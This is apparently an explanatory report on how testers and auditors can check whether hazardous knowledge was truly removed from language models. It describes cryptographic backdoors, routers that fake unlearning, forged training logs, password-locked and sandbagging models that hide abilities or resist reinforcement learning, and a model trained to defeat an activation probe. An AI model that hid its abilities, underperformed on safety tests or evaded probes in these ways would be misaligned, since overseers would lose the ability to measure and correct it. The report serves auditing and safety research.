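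Under Deeb and Roger's definition, model A's weights contain no information about the fact and model B's contain all of it, yet sampling can't tell the models apart.

### Undetectable backdoors

Model B is easy to build as a service, because a short program could check each prompt for the string and choose which of two models answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build the switch into a single neural network. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, without the bank finding out.

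The simplest version divides the input into n groups of values and computes one bit from each group. The switch turns on only if all n bits match a secret pattern. An input matches by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing at most n values. However, anyone who inspects the network or sees enough altered inputs can work out the pattern.

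A stronger version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The network contains the public key and checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the network gives whatever output the company chose, and otherwise it gives the original model's output. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient tester limited to queries can distinguish this network from the original. Even someone who reads the weights and finds the signature check can't produce an input that passes it.

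The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. The proof covers models that classify or score an input of fixed length, so it doesn't directly apply to language models, although a prompt could easily hold a signature. Under stronger assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid a backdoor in two simple kinds of network from testers who have all the weights.

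Further training may not break the switch. Every input a tester can produce fails the signature check, so in most natural designs that part of the network receives zero gradient and training leaves it unchanged. If a developer hid knowledge behind such a switch, a relearning test would presumably fail to detect it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a developer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it. The rebuilt network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Gradient descent uses the effect of changing each weight separately. No single weight can overturn the vote, so every effect is zero. A tester would notice, because fine-tuning couldn't teach the model invented facts either.

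*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker can install such a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, its trigger can't be as hard to work out as a digital signature. If training on labelled examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, the same number of examples would teach a defender's copy to recognise them too. This doesn't help an API tester, who lacks the weights and the supply of known triggers that Kaneko's defender has. Without having seen the trigger, the tester can't copy even a fixed password. The result also doesn't limit a developer who writes the switch directly into the weights.

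### Changed behaviour with unchanged weights

A developer can make a model look as if it has lost knowledge without cryptography or bad intentions. Offset unlearning, for example, leaves the large model's weights unchanged and adjusts its token scores as it generates text. The adjustment is the difference between the scores of two much smaller models, one of which has been through unlearning. When Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on Zephyr-7B in *CBD*, accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, fell only from 50.95% to 50.63%.

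Their own method, CBD, redirects prompts and never touches the large model:

1. They start with two copies of a model with 1.1 billion weights, and train one copy to respond differently from the other on hazardous prompts but similarly on ordinary ones.
2. When a prompt arrives, the service measures how much the two copies disagree.
3. If they disagree strongly, the untrained small copy answers. Otherwise Zephyr answers as usual.

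This lowered WMDP accuracy to 25.68%, almost exactly the score expected from guessing, while MMLU fell from 59.01% to 52.67%. Zephyr's weights were unchanged, but a tester who looked only at the WMDP score would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Preparing the small models took about three minutes.

On TOFU, Xie and colleagues could compare CBD with a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. CBD's answers about those authors scored 38% for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 40% for that reference model and 92% for the original model. On this measure, CBD looked almost the same as the reference model, even though it still held the facts.

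Xie and colleagues acknowledge that CBD reduces exposure at the service "rather than erasing it from the target parameters", and that it works only if every request goes through the router. In the WMDP experiment, the router sent about 89% of prompts to the right model, so a persistent tester could probably find hazardous questions that reach Zephyr. CBD is therefore an imperfect version of model B, but it still defeats the field's standard test.

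### Honest and deceptive developers

An honest developer may believe a removal worked when it only suppressed the knowledge. The developer gives customers the model it described, and nobody designed the suppression to survive a tester's fine-tuning. Relearning tests suit this case well, and they have shown that most of the unlearning methods researchers tried them on left the knowledge recoverable.

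A negative result also means more when the developer is honest. Deeb and Roger's original set of random birthdays contained duplicate names with different dates. On the corrected set, retraining no longer recovered the unlearned birthdays, though it still recovered facts in their other three datasets. They had done the unlearning themselves and had the weights, so real removal is a plausible explanation. The result also suggests that facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which makes them a poor stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

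Even an honest developer has to explain how the service works. If a router like CBD's stayed in front of the tuned model, it would keep sending hazardous questions to the small model, and the tester would see no recovered knowledge, however well the fine-tuning had worked.

If the developer is deceptive, the tester can't be sure which model was fine-tuned, because nothing ties a tuned model's name to particular weights. The developer could fine-tune model A, which lacks the knowledge, instead of B. The tester would then see exactly what a model without the knowledge would do, including normal learning of invented facts. The developer could also alter the answers or the training logs. The tester sees only a service that takes in files and prompts and returns text, so the two-model argument applies to the whole service.

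Perfect deception would be expensive because the developer would need a real model A. They would have to train a second frontier model without the hazardous subject, or use a weaker model and risk that the tester notices. It would be cheaper to use a router that switches to a weaker model only when the file or prompt concerns that subject. Careful testing might catch this, since the answers would also get worse on harmless questions that the router mistook for hazardous ones.

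### Why the final weights cannot prove what the training data were

Even if a developer gave an auditor the weights and a training log that contains no hazardous documents, this would not prove that the knowledge is gone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They considered a developer that has not changed the model but wants to convince an auditor that it has removed certain examples.

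Each training step adjusts the weights using an average over a small batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. The developer can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains an unwanted example with one that lacks it but has nearly the same effect. The new log leads to the same weights, within the small error that auditors have to allow for differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They compare it to a castle built from friends' toy bricks. When one friend asks for a brick back, the builder hands over an identical brick from another friend and leaves the castle as it was.

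Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only whether the developer carried out a particular procedure. They suggest verifiable computation, in which the developer produces a cryptographic proof that it ran the procedure correctly.

This matters most for step claims, because a log that matches the weights doesn't prove that the developer filtered the data. An absence claim can still be refuted even when the log matches. If the model reliably states an arbitrary fact that appears nowhere in the log, the log is wrong or incomplete, or someone chose the batches to match weights that already contained the fact.

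### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers have built imperfect versions of model B to see how well tests work when they know the right answer. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one correct example often recovered most of it. Recovering it on MMLU questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

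Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password. But if the training examples were often wrong, the models didn't fully recover, no matter how many examples were used. A tester who doesn't know the right answers could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tried prompting with worked examples, training against refusals and ordinary fine-tuning on models of this kind. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploration Hacking* that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

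Taylor and colleagues tested whether people could detect abilities deliberately hidden in models. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests, and a blue team had to identify which ones. One of the two, Cedar, had 70 billion weights. The red team had trained it to reproduce the token probabilities of an 8-billion-weight model unless it received a password.

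The blue team first spent 160 hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It concluded that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example exposed Cedar as deceptive. Later analysis showed that the same training would have exposed the other deceptive model, but the team had run out of time.

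The false alarms matter just as much for testing removal claims. One of the honest models was a copy of the 8-billion-weight model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The team put the chance that it was holding back at 95%, partly because it expected more from a model of that size. The game's rules also encouraged confident answers. An outsider could make the same mistake about a closed model that really lacks some knowledge. Taylor and colleagues didn't let the red team lower the honest models' test scores by more than five percentage points, because they had no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability.

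Jang and colleagues studied models trained to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding the good answers it would reward. On WMDP biosecurity questions, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model that tried to pick wrong answers from 25% to over 50%. It did not improve the accuracy of another model that always picked the shortest option.

They also trained models to underperform only when a prompt contained a sign of a safety test. The table compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

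| Hidden ability | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity questions with a search tool | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose from 80% to 98% in 10 steps |
| Coding, weakly locked | Performance doubled or tripled | Full recovery in about 80 steps |
| Coding, strongly locked | Little change | Full recovery in about 100 steps |

This matters for closed models because Microsoft offers only reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and GPT-5. A tester could fail to recover knowledge from those models even if ordinary fine-tuning would have revealed it immediately.

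Jang and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini read the coding model's final answers. It reliably distinguished the locked model from smaller models whose equally poor performance was genuine. GPT-5 mini did much better than the blue team did with transcripts, but Jang and colleagues' models were easier to detect. They reasoned explicitly about underperforming and wrote code with deliberate bugs, while Cedar copied the mistakes of a real weaker model.

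Supervised fine-tuning on good examples of the hidden task recovered most or all of the ability in nearly all these experiments. That is encouraging for relearning tests, but the researchers had created the locks through fairly light fine-tuning and had not designed them to survive supervised fine-tuning. The locked models also had no control over the training. A deceptive developer could design a lock to survive supervised fine-tuning and would also control the training done through its API.

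### Are secret triggers realistic?

None of these papers reports that a developer has hidden hazardous knowledge behind a secret string, and most developers have little reason to. But companies have cheated on tests before, and Greenblatt and colleagues compare the risk to how Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions.

The argument also applies when no one has planted a trigger. After unlearning, some prompts can still bring out a fact, and the developer and the tester may not know which ones. The random string is an extreme case in which the chance of finding the right prompt is easy to calculate. Real leftover triggers are often much easier to find, which is why rewording or translating a question sometimes recovers the fact.

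A developer could also openly create something close to model B by using GRAM to give only approved laboratories a virology module. The secret string would then be an approved account's API key, a long code that identifies the customer. Someone testing through a public account would have no realistic chance of guessing it.

### How much failed attempts count

A failed attempt to recover knowledge is evidence that it was removed, but only as opposed to being suppressed in a way the test could have detected. Suppose a tester starts with the beliefs in the second column below and uses a test that detects ordinary suppression 95% of the time but never detects a well-hidden trigger. The numbers are illustrative.

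| Possibility | Before the test | After the test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removed the knowledge | 50% | 87% |
| The knowledge is suppressed in an ordinary way | 45% | 4% |
| The knowledge is hidden too well for the test | 5% | 9% |

The test is worth running because it raises the probability of removal from 50% to 87%. But even a test that detected every case of ordinary suppression could raise it only to 91%. Before the test, removal was ten times as likely as good hiding, and the test can't change that ratio because it gives the same result in both cases. Only other evidence, such as an inspection of how the developer trained the model and runs the service, can change it.

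The 95% detection rate also needs justification. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out conditions under which fine-tuning would reveal a hidden ability. The model must hold back on the training examples as well as the test questions, the training must penalise holding back, and the penalty must be enough to stop it. The first condition could fail if a developer hid only a few of the most dangerous facts, because the model would answer the training questions normally and training would have nothing to correct.

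A tester can also look for scores that don't fit the model's general ability. If a model does very well on the rest of biology but no better than chance on one branch of virology, its developer has probably treated that subject differently. But like traces of unlearning in a model's writing, this doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed.

### Is suppression enough while the weights stay secret?

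A developer could argue that removal doesn't matter if nobody outside can extract the knowledge. This is largely right for people who can only send prompts, because without the secret string they get no more help from model B than from model A. Outside tests are also better suited to this weaker claim, because they directly measure how much outsiders can extract with a given amount of effort.

The argument fails if someone steals the weights. A router like CBD's protects only the service, so a thief who copied the large model alone would have the knowledge immediately. A thief could also fine-tune the model without any screening, which can undo simple locks in only 10 to 100 steps. Redwood Research notes that a developer can keep retesting a model as methods improve, and can respond to new dangers, as long as the model stays secure on its servers. The developer can't do this with a stolen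 copy.

Removal isn't a complete defence against theft either, because a thief could teach the hazardous material back to the model. But the thief would have to find that material first, which could be very hard if the details are rare or unpublished.

Publishing the weights later would create the same problem. A developer might accept suppression while a model is closed, then release the weights years afterwards, when the model no longer seems advanced. The developer controls a release, unlike a theft, so it could test the model again first or decide not to release it. But if the developer had described the suppression as removal, the people deciding might not realise the knowledge was still there.

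Fine-tuning access can undo suppression even when the weights are secret. In open models, even unrelated training text largely undid RMU and circuit breaking, so a customer could accidentally restore hazardous knowledge with a training file that contained nothing suspicious. Screening uploaded files would miss this, so a provider that relies on suppression has to test every tuned model for the hazardous subject.

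## What would access to activations or weights add?

With the weights, a tester can run the model without the service around it, read its activations and change it in any way. This makes it much easier to catch knowledge that a developer has only suppressed. Even this access can't prove that the knowledge is gone, partly because fine-tuning can bring back a fact that the activations showed no sign of. Developers rarely give outsiders the weights, but several forms of access fall between having the weights and using an ordinary API.

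### Running the model without the service

Some kinds of suppression stop working once the tester has the weights. Filters, added instructions and routers like CBD's are separate from the model, so the tester can leave them out and query the model directly. The tester can also leave out unlearning methods that only rewrite the prompt or adjust the token scores.

The tester also gets a score for every token in the vocabulary, while an API may return scores for only the few most likely tokens. Hu and colleagues needed the full list to recover the postcodes in their study of private information. Unlearning had pushed the right characters to the bottom of the ranking, so they considered only letters and digits and picked the least likely one at each step. If the model had really lost the postcodes, there would be no reason for the right characters to rank last.

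Fine-tuning is also much less restricted than it is on a commercial service. The tester can choose the optimiser, the learning rate and which weights change, and nobody screens the training file. They can also add layers to undo a defence like SpecDef, delete some of the weights, or store the weights at lower precision. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work in which lower precision brought back some unlearned knowledge, but it barely helped recover the private data in their own tests, so a tester should try several kinds of change.

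### The Probe of Internal Recognition

In the Concealed Information Test, a forensic method, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts this test to activations with the Probe of Internal Recognition, which works on multiple-choice questions.

1. The tester collects questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything.
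2. For each option, the tester records the activations at its last token in one of the middle layers. This gives a list of numbers, x.
3. For each question, the tester subtracts the average x of the wrong options, or distractors, from the x of the right one.
4. The average of these differences over all the questions is the recognition direction, w.
5. On a new question, the tester scores each option j by its projection onto that direction, rⱼ = xⱼ · w, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

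The highest-scoring option is the one the model appears to represent as correct. All the options share a question and a subject, so subtracting the distractors removes much of what the options have in common and leaves what distinguishes the right answer.

Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers. The probe still picked out the right option with accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models lacked the knowledge to answer. Random guessing would score 0.25. The probe also scored 0.93 on a password-locked model and 0.90 on a model with circuit breaking, both built by other researchers.

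Ten known questions were enough to find a usable direction, and a direction found with MMLU questions scored 0.80 on WMDP. A tester could therefore set up the probe with harmless questions and use hazardous ones only for the final measurement.

The model also seems to use this direction when it chooses an answer. When Dingeto added it to the activations at a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B picked that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is modest, but it would be hard to explain if the direction were only a by-product.

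### Activations compared with cues in the output

A tester who can see token probabilities can look for signs of concealment without seeing activations. For example, a model may be less confident in a deliberately wrong answer than in a right one. Dingeto compared such cues with an internal measure, the gap between a probe's score for the option the model recognised and its score for the option the model gave.

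The table shows how well each measure separated hidden answers from unknown ones. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen hidden answer scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Activations | Output cues | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless given a trigger | 0.72 | 0.65 | Not reported |
| Password-locked | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
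| Circuit-broken | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Activations added fairly little for the last two models because their wrong answers had low confidence, which an outsider can see. Activations helped much more when a model hid its knowledge by giving confident wrong answers. In a further experiment with Gemma, the score for output cues fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the wrong answers became more confident, while the score for activations stayed near 0.95. Dingeto tested this on only one model.

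The internal measure also requires a copy of the model from before the developer altered it. The developer would normally have one, but an outsider would have to ask for it.

### When the activations show nothing

The probe gave very different results on unlearned models. After RMU, its accuracy on Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 it scored on questions the model had never been able to answer. On biology questions, its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.85 to 0.36 after RMU and 0.38 after NPO. Accuracy remained higher on Zephyr-7B, falling from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and 0.51 after NPO. Dingeto interprets a fall to the level of questions the model could never answer as evidence that the knowledge is gone rather than just suppressed.

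That conflicts with the relearning tests, in which a little fine-tuning restored most of what RMU and NPO had apparently removed. Both results can be correct because they measure different things. For a fixed prompt, the activations are calculated from the weights, so by the data-processing inequality

I(activations; Y) ≤ I(weights; Y),

where Y is the answer. The left side can be zero while the right side is not. RMU deliberately scrambles activations on hazardous text, and these are what the probe measures. A small change to the weights may stop the scrambling and let the rest of the network produce the answer again.

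Dingeto counts knowledge as erased when no prompt, password or trigger recovers it, even if light fine-tuning might. Deeb and Roger count knowledge as only suppressed if fine-tuning can recover it from the weights. A high score on the probe is therefore good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but a low score is weak evidence of removal unless relearning tests also fail to recover it.

A low probe score can also come from damage beyond the target subject. When Dingeto unlearned only cybersecurity, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.34 on that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

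A developer could also train a model to defeat the probe. Dingeto built one that answered 71% of questions correctly when given a trigger. Without the trigger, the probe's accuracy was 0.34, close to the 0.31 for unknown questions, and more complex probes did no better. However, an ordinary API user could have noticed the hidden knowledge from the model's answers. Only 11% were correct without the trigger, so the model must still have been working out the correct answers to avoid them.

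### Measuring residual knowledge in bits

In another audit, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared a model's activations before and after unlearning. They trained a simple classifier on each version's activations to tell whether a text belonged to the forget set, and required the two classifiers to agree. They call the information that both versions share "residual knowledge", which can't exceed one bit because the classifiers answer a yes-or-no question.

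These are their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on TOFU:

| Method | Residual knowledge, in bits |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the forget set | 0.002 |

The near-zero result for the retrained model is a useful check, since that model never saw the forgotten authors. Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks across three model families (0.60 to 0.71). But the figures are lower bounds, because a better classifier might find more. They also measure whether a model can still tell forgotten texts from others, not whether it knows facts such as an author's birthplace. RMU's low figure is no more reassuring than its low score on the recognition probe.

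### Scattered activations

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tried to detect knowledge without an earlier version of the model. They gave a model a question about a subject, then the same question with the identifying name replaced, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The differences from many such pairs should point in roughly the same direction if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

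They compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about the invented TOFU authors in ten models. On a scale from 0 to 2, scatter averaged about 1.2 higher for the invented authors, and it was higher in every model. This was an easy test, because a famous character and an invented author differ in more than whether the model has learned facts about them. For example, the names of famous characters are much more common in text.

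The results after unlearning were harder to interpret. Peleg and colleagues used five unlearning methods on three models, then tried to recover the knowledge without fine-tuning. With one measure of scatter, more scatter correlated with less recovery from worked examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). With other measures, it correlated with more recovery, both when they steered the activations (0.48) and when they added an optimised string to the prompt (0.45). An auditor therefore can't treat greater scatter as a general sign of removal.

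The method did detect one clear case of suppression. After gradient ascent, a Llama 3 model's answers had no measurable overlap with the correct answers, but its scatter had barely changed.

### When prompts work better than activations

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a code word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret using various tools.

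The best technique needed no access to activations or weights. The researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue, which revealed the secret over 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Some APIs don't let users write the start of a reply. Tools that interpret activations generally did better than plain questioning but worse than this technique.

Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the activations may contain no trace of it. A tester who reads activations should therefore ask questions that the model can't answer without using the knowledge. In an earlier version of the experiment, the activation tools seemed unrealistically effective on the code-word model because its narrow training data had biased the activations towards the secret. Tools that succeed on a model built for an experiment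 may do worse on one whose developer suppressed knowledge during ordinary development.

### Fine-tuning as a guide to undiscovered prompts

No tester can try every prompt, but fine-tuning may give a cautious estimate of what the best prompt could extract. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B unlearned with eight methods. They used five prompt attacks and six "tampering" attacks, which alter activations or weights.

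The table shows accuracy on WMDP biosecurity questions for four of the methods. The original model scored 70%.

| Method | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone using only prompts would have found almost nothing in the circuit-broken model. Che and colleagues fine-tuned for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points, which is far too fast for the model to have learned the subject from scratch. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but its models often produced disfluent text, so this is probably another case of a damaged model appearing resistant.

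On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

This helps judge how much a user could extract from a suppressed model. If fine-tuning recovers little, an undiscovered prompt will probably recover little too. But there were five exceptions in 65, so fine-tuning doesn't give a guaranteed upper limit, and all the models came from the same original. *TamperBench* (2026) has since combined many attacks and defences in one toolkit, which should make it easier to repeat such comparisons on other models.

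### Why full access still falls short of proof

The formal definition of removal covers every procedure anyone could apply to the weights, but a tester can try only some. Withstanding many prompts, probes and fine-tuning settings is strong evidence of removal, because most known suppression methods fail at least one such test. Someone could still invent a test that finds knowledge the earlier ones missed. A deceptive developer might also hide the knowledge where testers can't find it, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors in some simple networks can be undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights.

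In the earlier illustration, the probabilities before testing were 50% for removal, 45% for ordinary suppression and 5% for well-hidden knowledge. Suppose tests on the weights detect 99% of ordinary suppression and half of the well-hidden cases. If they find nothing, the probability of removal rises to about 94%, compared with 87% for the API test. These detection rates are invented, but the example shows how better access can add a good deal of confidence and still leave some doubt.

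Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that understanding how the model calculates its answers could provide evidence that a failure can't occur, but they describe scaling up this approach as an open challenge.

### The dispute over deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests are too weak for serious audits because testers can't study the model separately from its filters, and because a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers without fixing the underlying problem. They want auditors to have the weights as well as training data, documentation and internal test results. The filter's records and the model from before unlearning would probably be the most useful extra material for testing a removal claim.

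Developers worry that if a model leaked, a rival could copy it or a criminal could remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". This is a serious concern for audits of data filtering, because a list of the removed documents would also be a guide to hazardous literature.

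Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work without taking the weights off the developer's servers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors routinely handle confidential information under contract. Auditors may pose less risk than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire. But some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues accept that developers need a way to challenge particular requests.

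*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it carries fewer risks and shows how a system would behave in practice. Both are good reasons to keep testing through the API even when the weights are available.

### Access short of the weights

Testers who get a version without refusal training or filters also need to know whether the developer removed the knowledge before or after refusal training. If the developer removed it afterward, a version without refusal training might never have gone through unlearning, and a correct answer from that version would not be evidence about the public model.

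The developer could also run tests on request. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests there, and then submit them to run on the real model. An auditor could prepare the recognition probe this way and receive only the scores. But the auditor would have to trust the developer to use the right model and report every result. Including facts the model certainly knows in the test would catch mistakes, but probably not deliberate cheating.

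A stronger arrangement, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, lets auditors run any procedure on the real model but prevents them from copying its weights. That would allow every internal test described here, including relearning tests with many settings.

Cryptographic records of training could support a claim about data filtering. While training a model, a developer could publish hashes of the data and of the weights it saves along the way. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. An auditor could later check the data against the hashes, search it for hazardous documents, and rerun random stretches of training to see whether training on the data turns one set of saved weights into the next.

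Publishing the hashes early would make it harder to rewrite the training log after a dispute, the forgery that Thudi and colleagues described. It wouldn't stop a developer who trained the model in secret and prepared a clean log before publishing anything. A cryptographic proof of the computation could spare the auditor from rerunning it, but producing the proof generally takes much more computing than the computation itself. The auditor would still have to decide which documents count as hazardous and confirm that customers get the model in the record.

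### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. That could include fine-tuning models and reading their activations, but the description alone doesn't confirm this.

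OpenAI announced a programme with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives its purpose as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The best-described projects are about how models behave:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control.
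- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

The other two are METR and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting activations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's commitment.

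Neither "employee-like" nor "scoped" access specifies which tests an assessor may run, so an assessor reporting on a removal claim would need to state whether the team read activations, fine-tuned the model, or did both.

Embedded assessors could be especially useful for removal claims because they can be present before the developer finishes a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version misses problems that arise earlier in development. An assessor present during training could also examine the data filter and keep access to the pre-unlearning model, which the information-decomposition audit and Dingeto's detector both require.

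Even if an auditor had access to activations or weights, the public might see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Under similar terms, an audit of a removal claim could give the public a verdict without the scores needed to check it.
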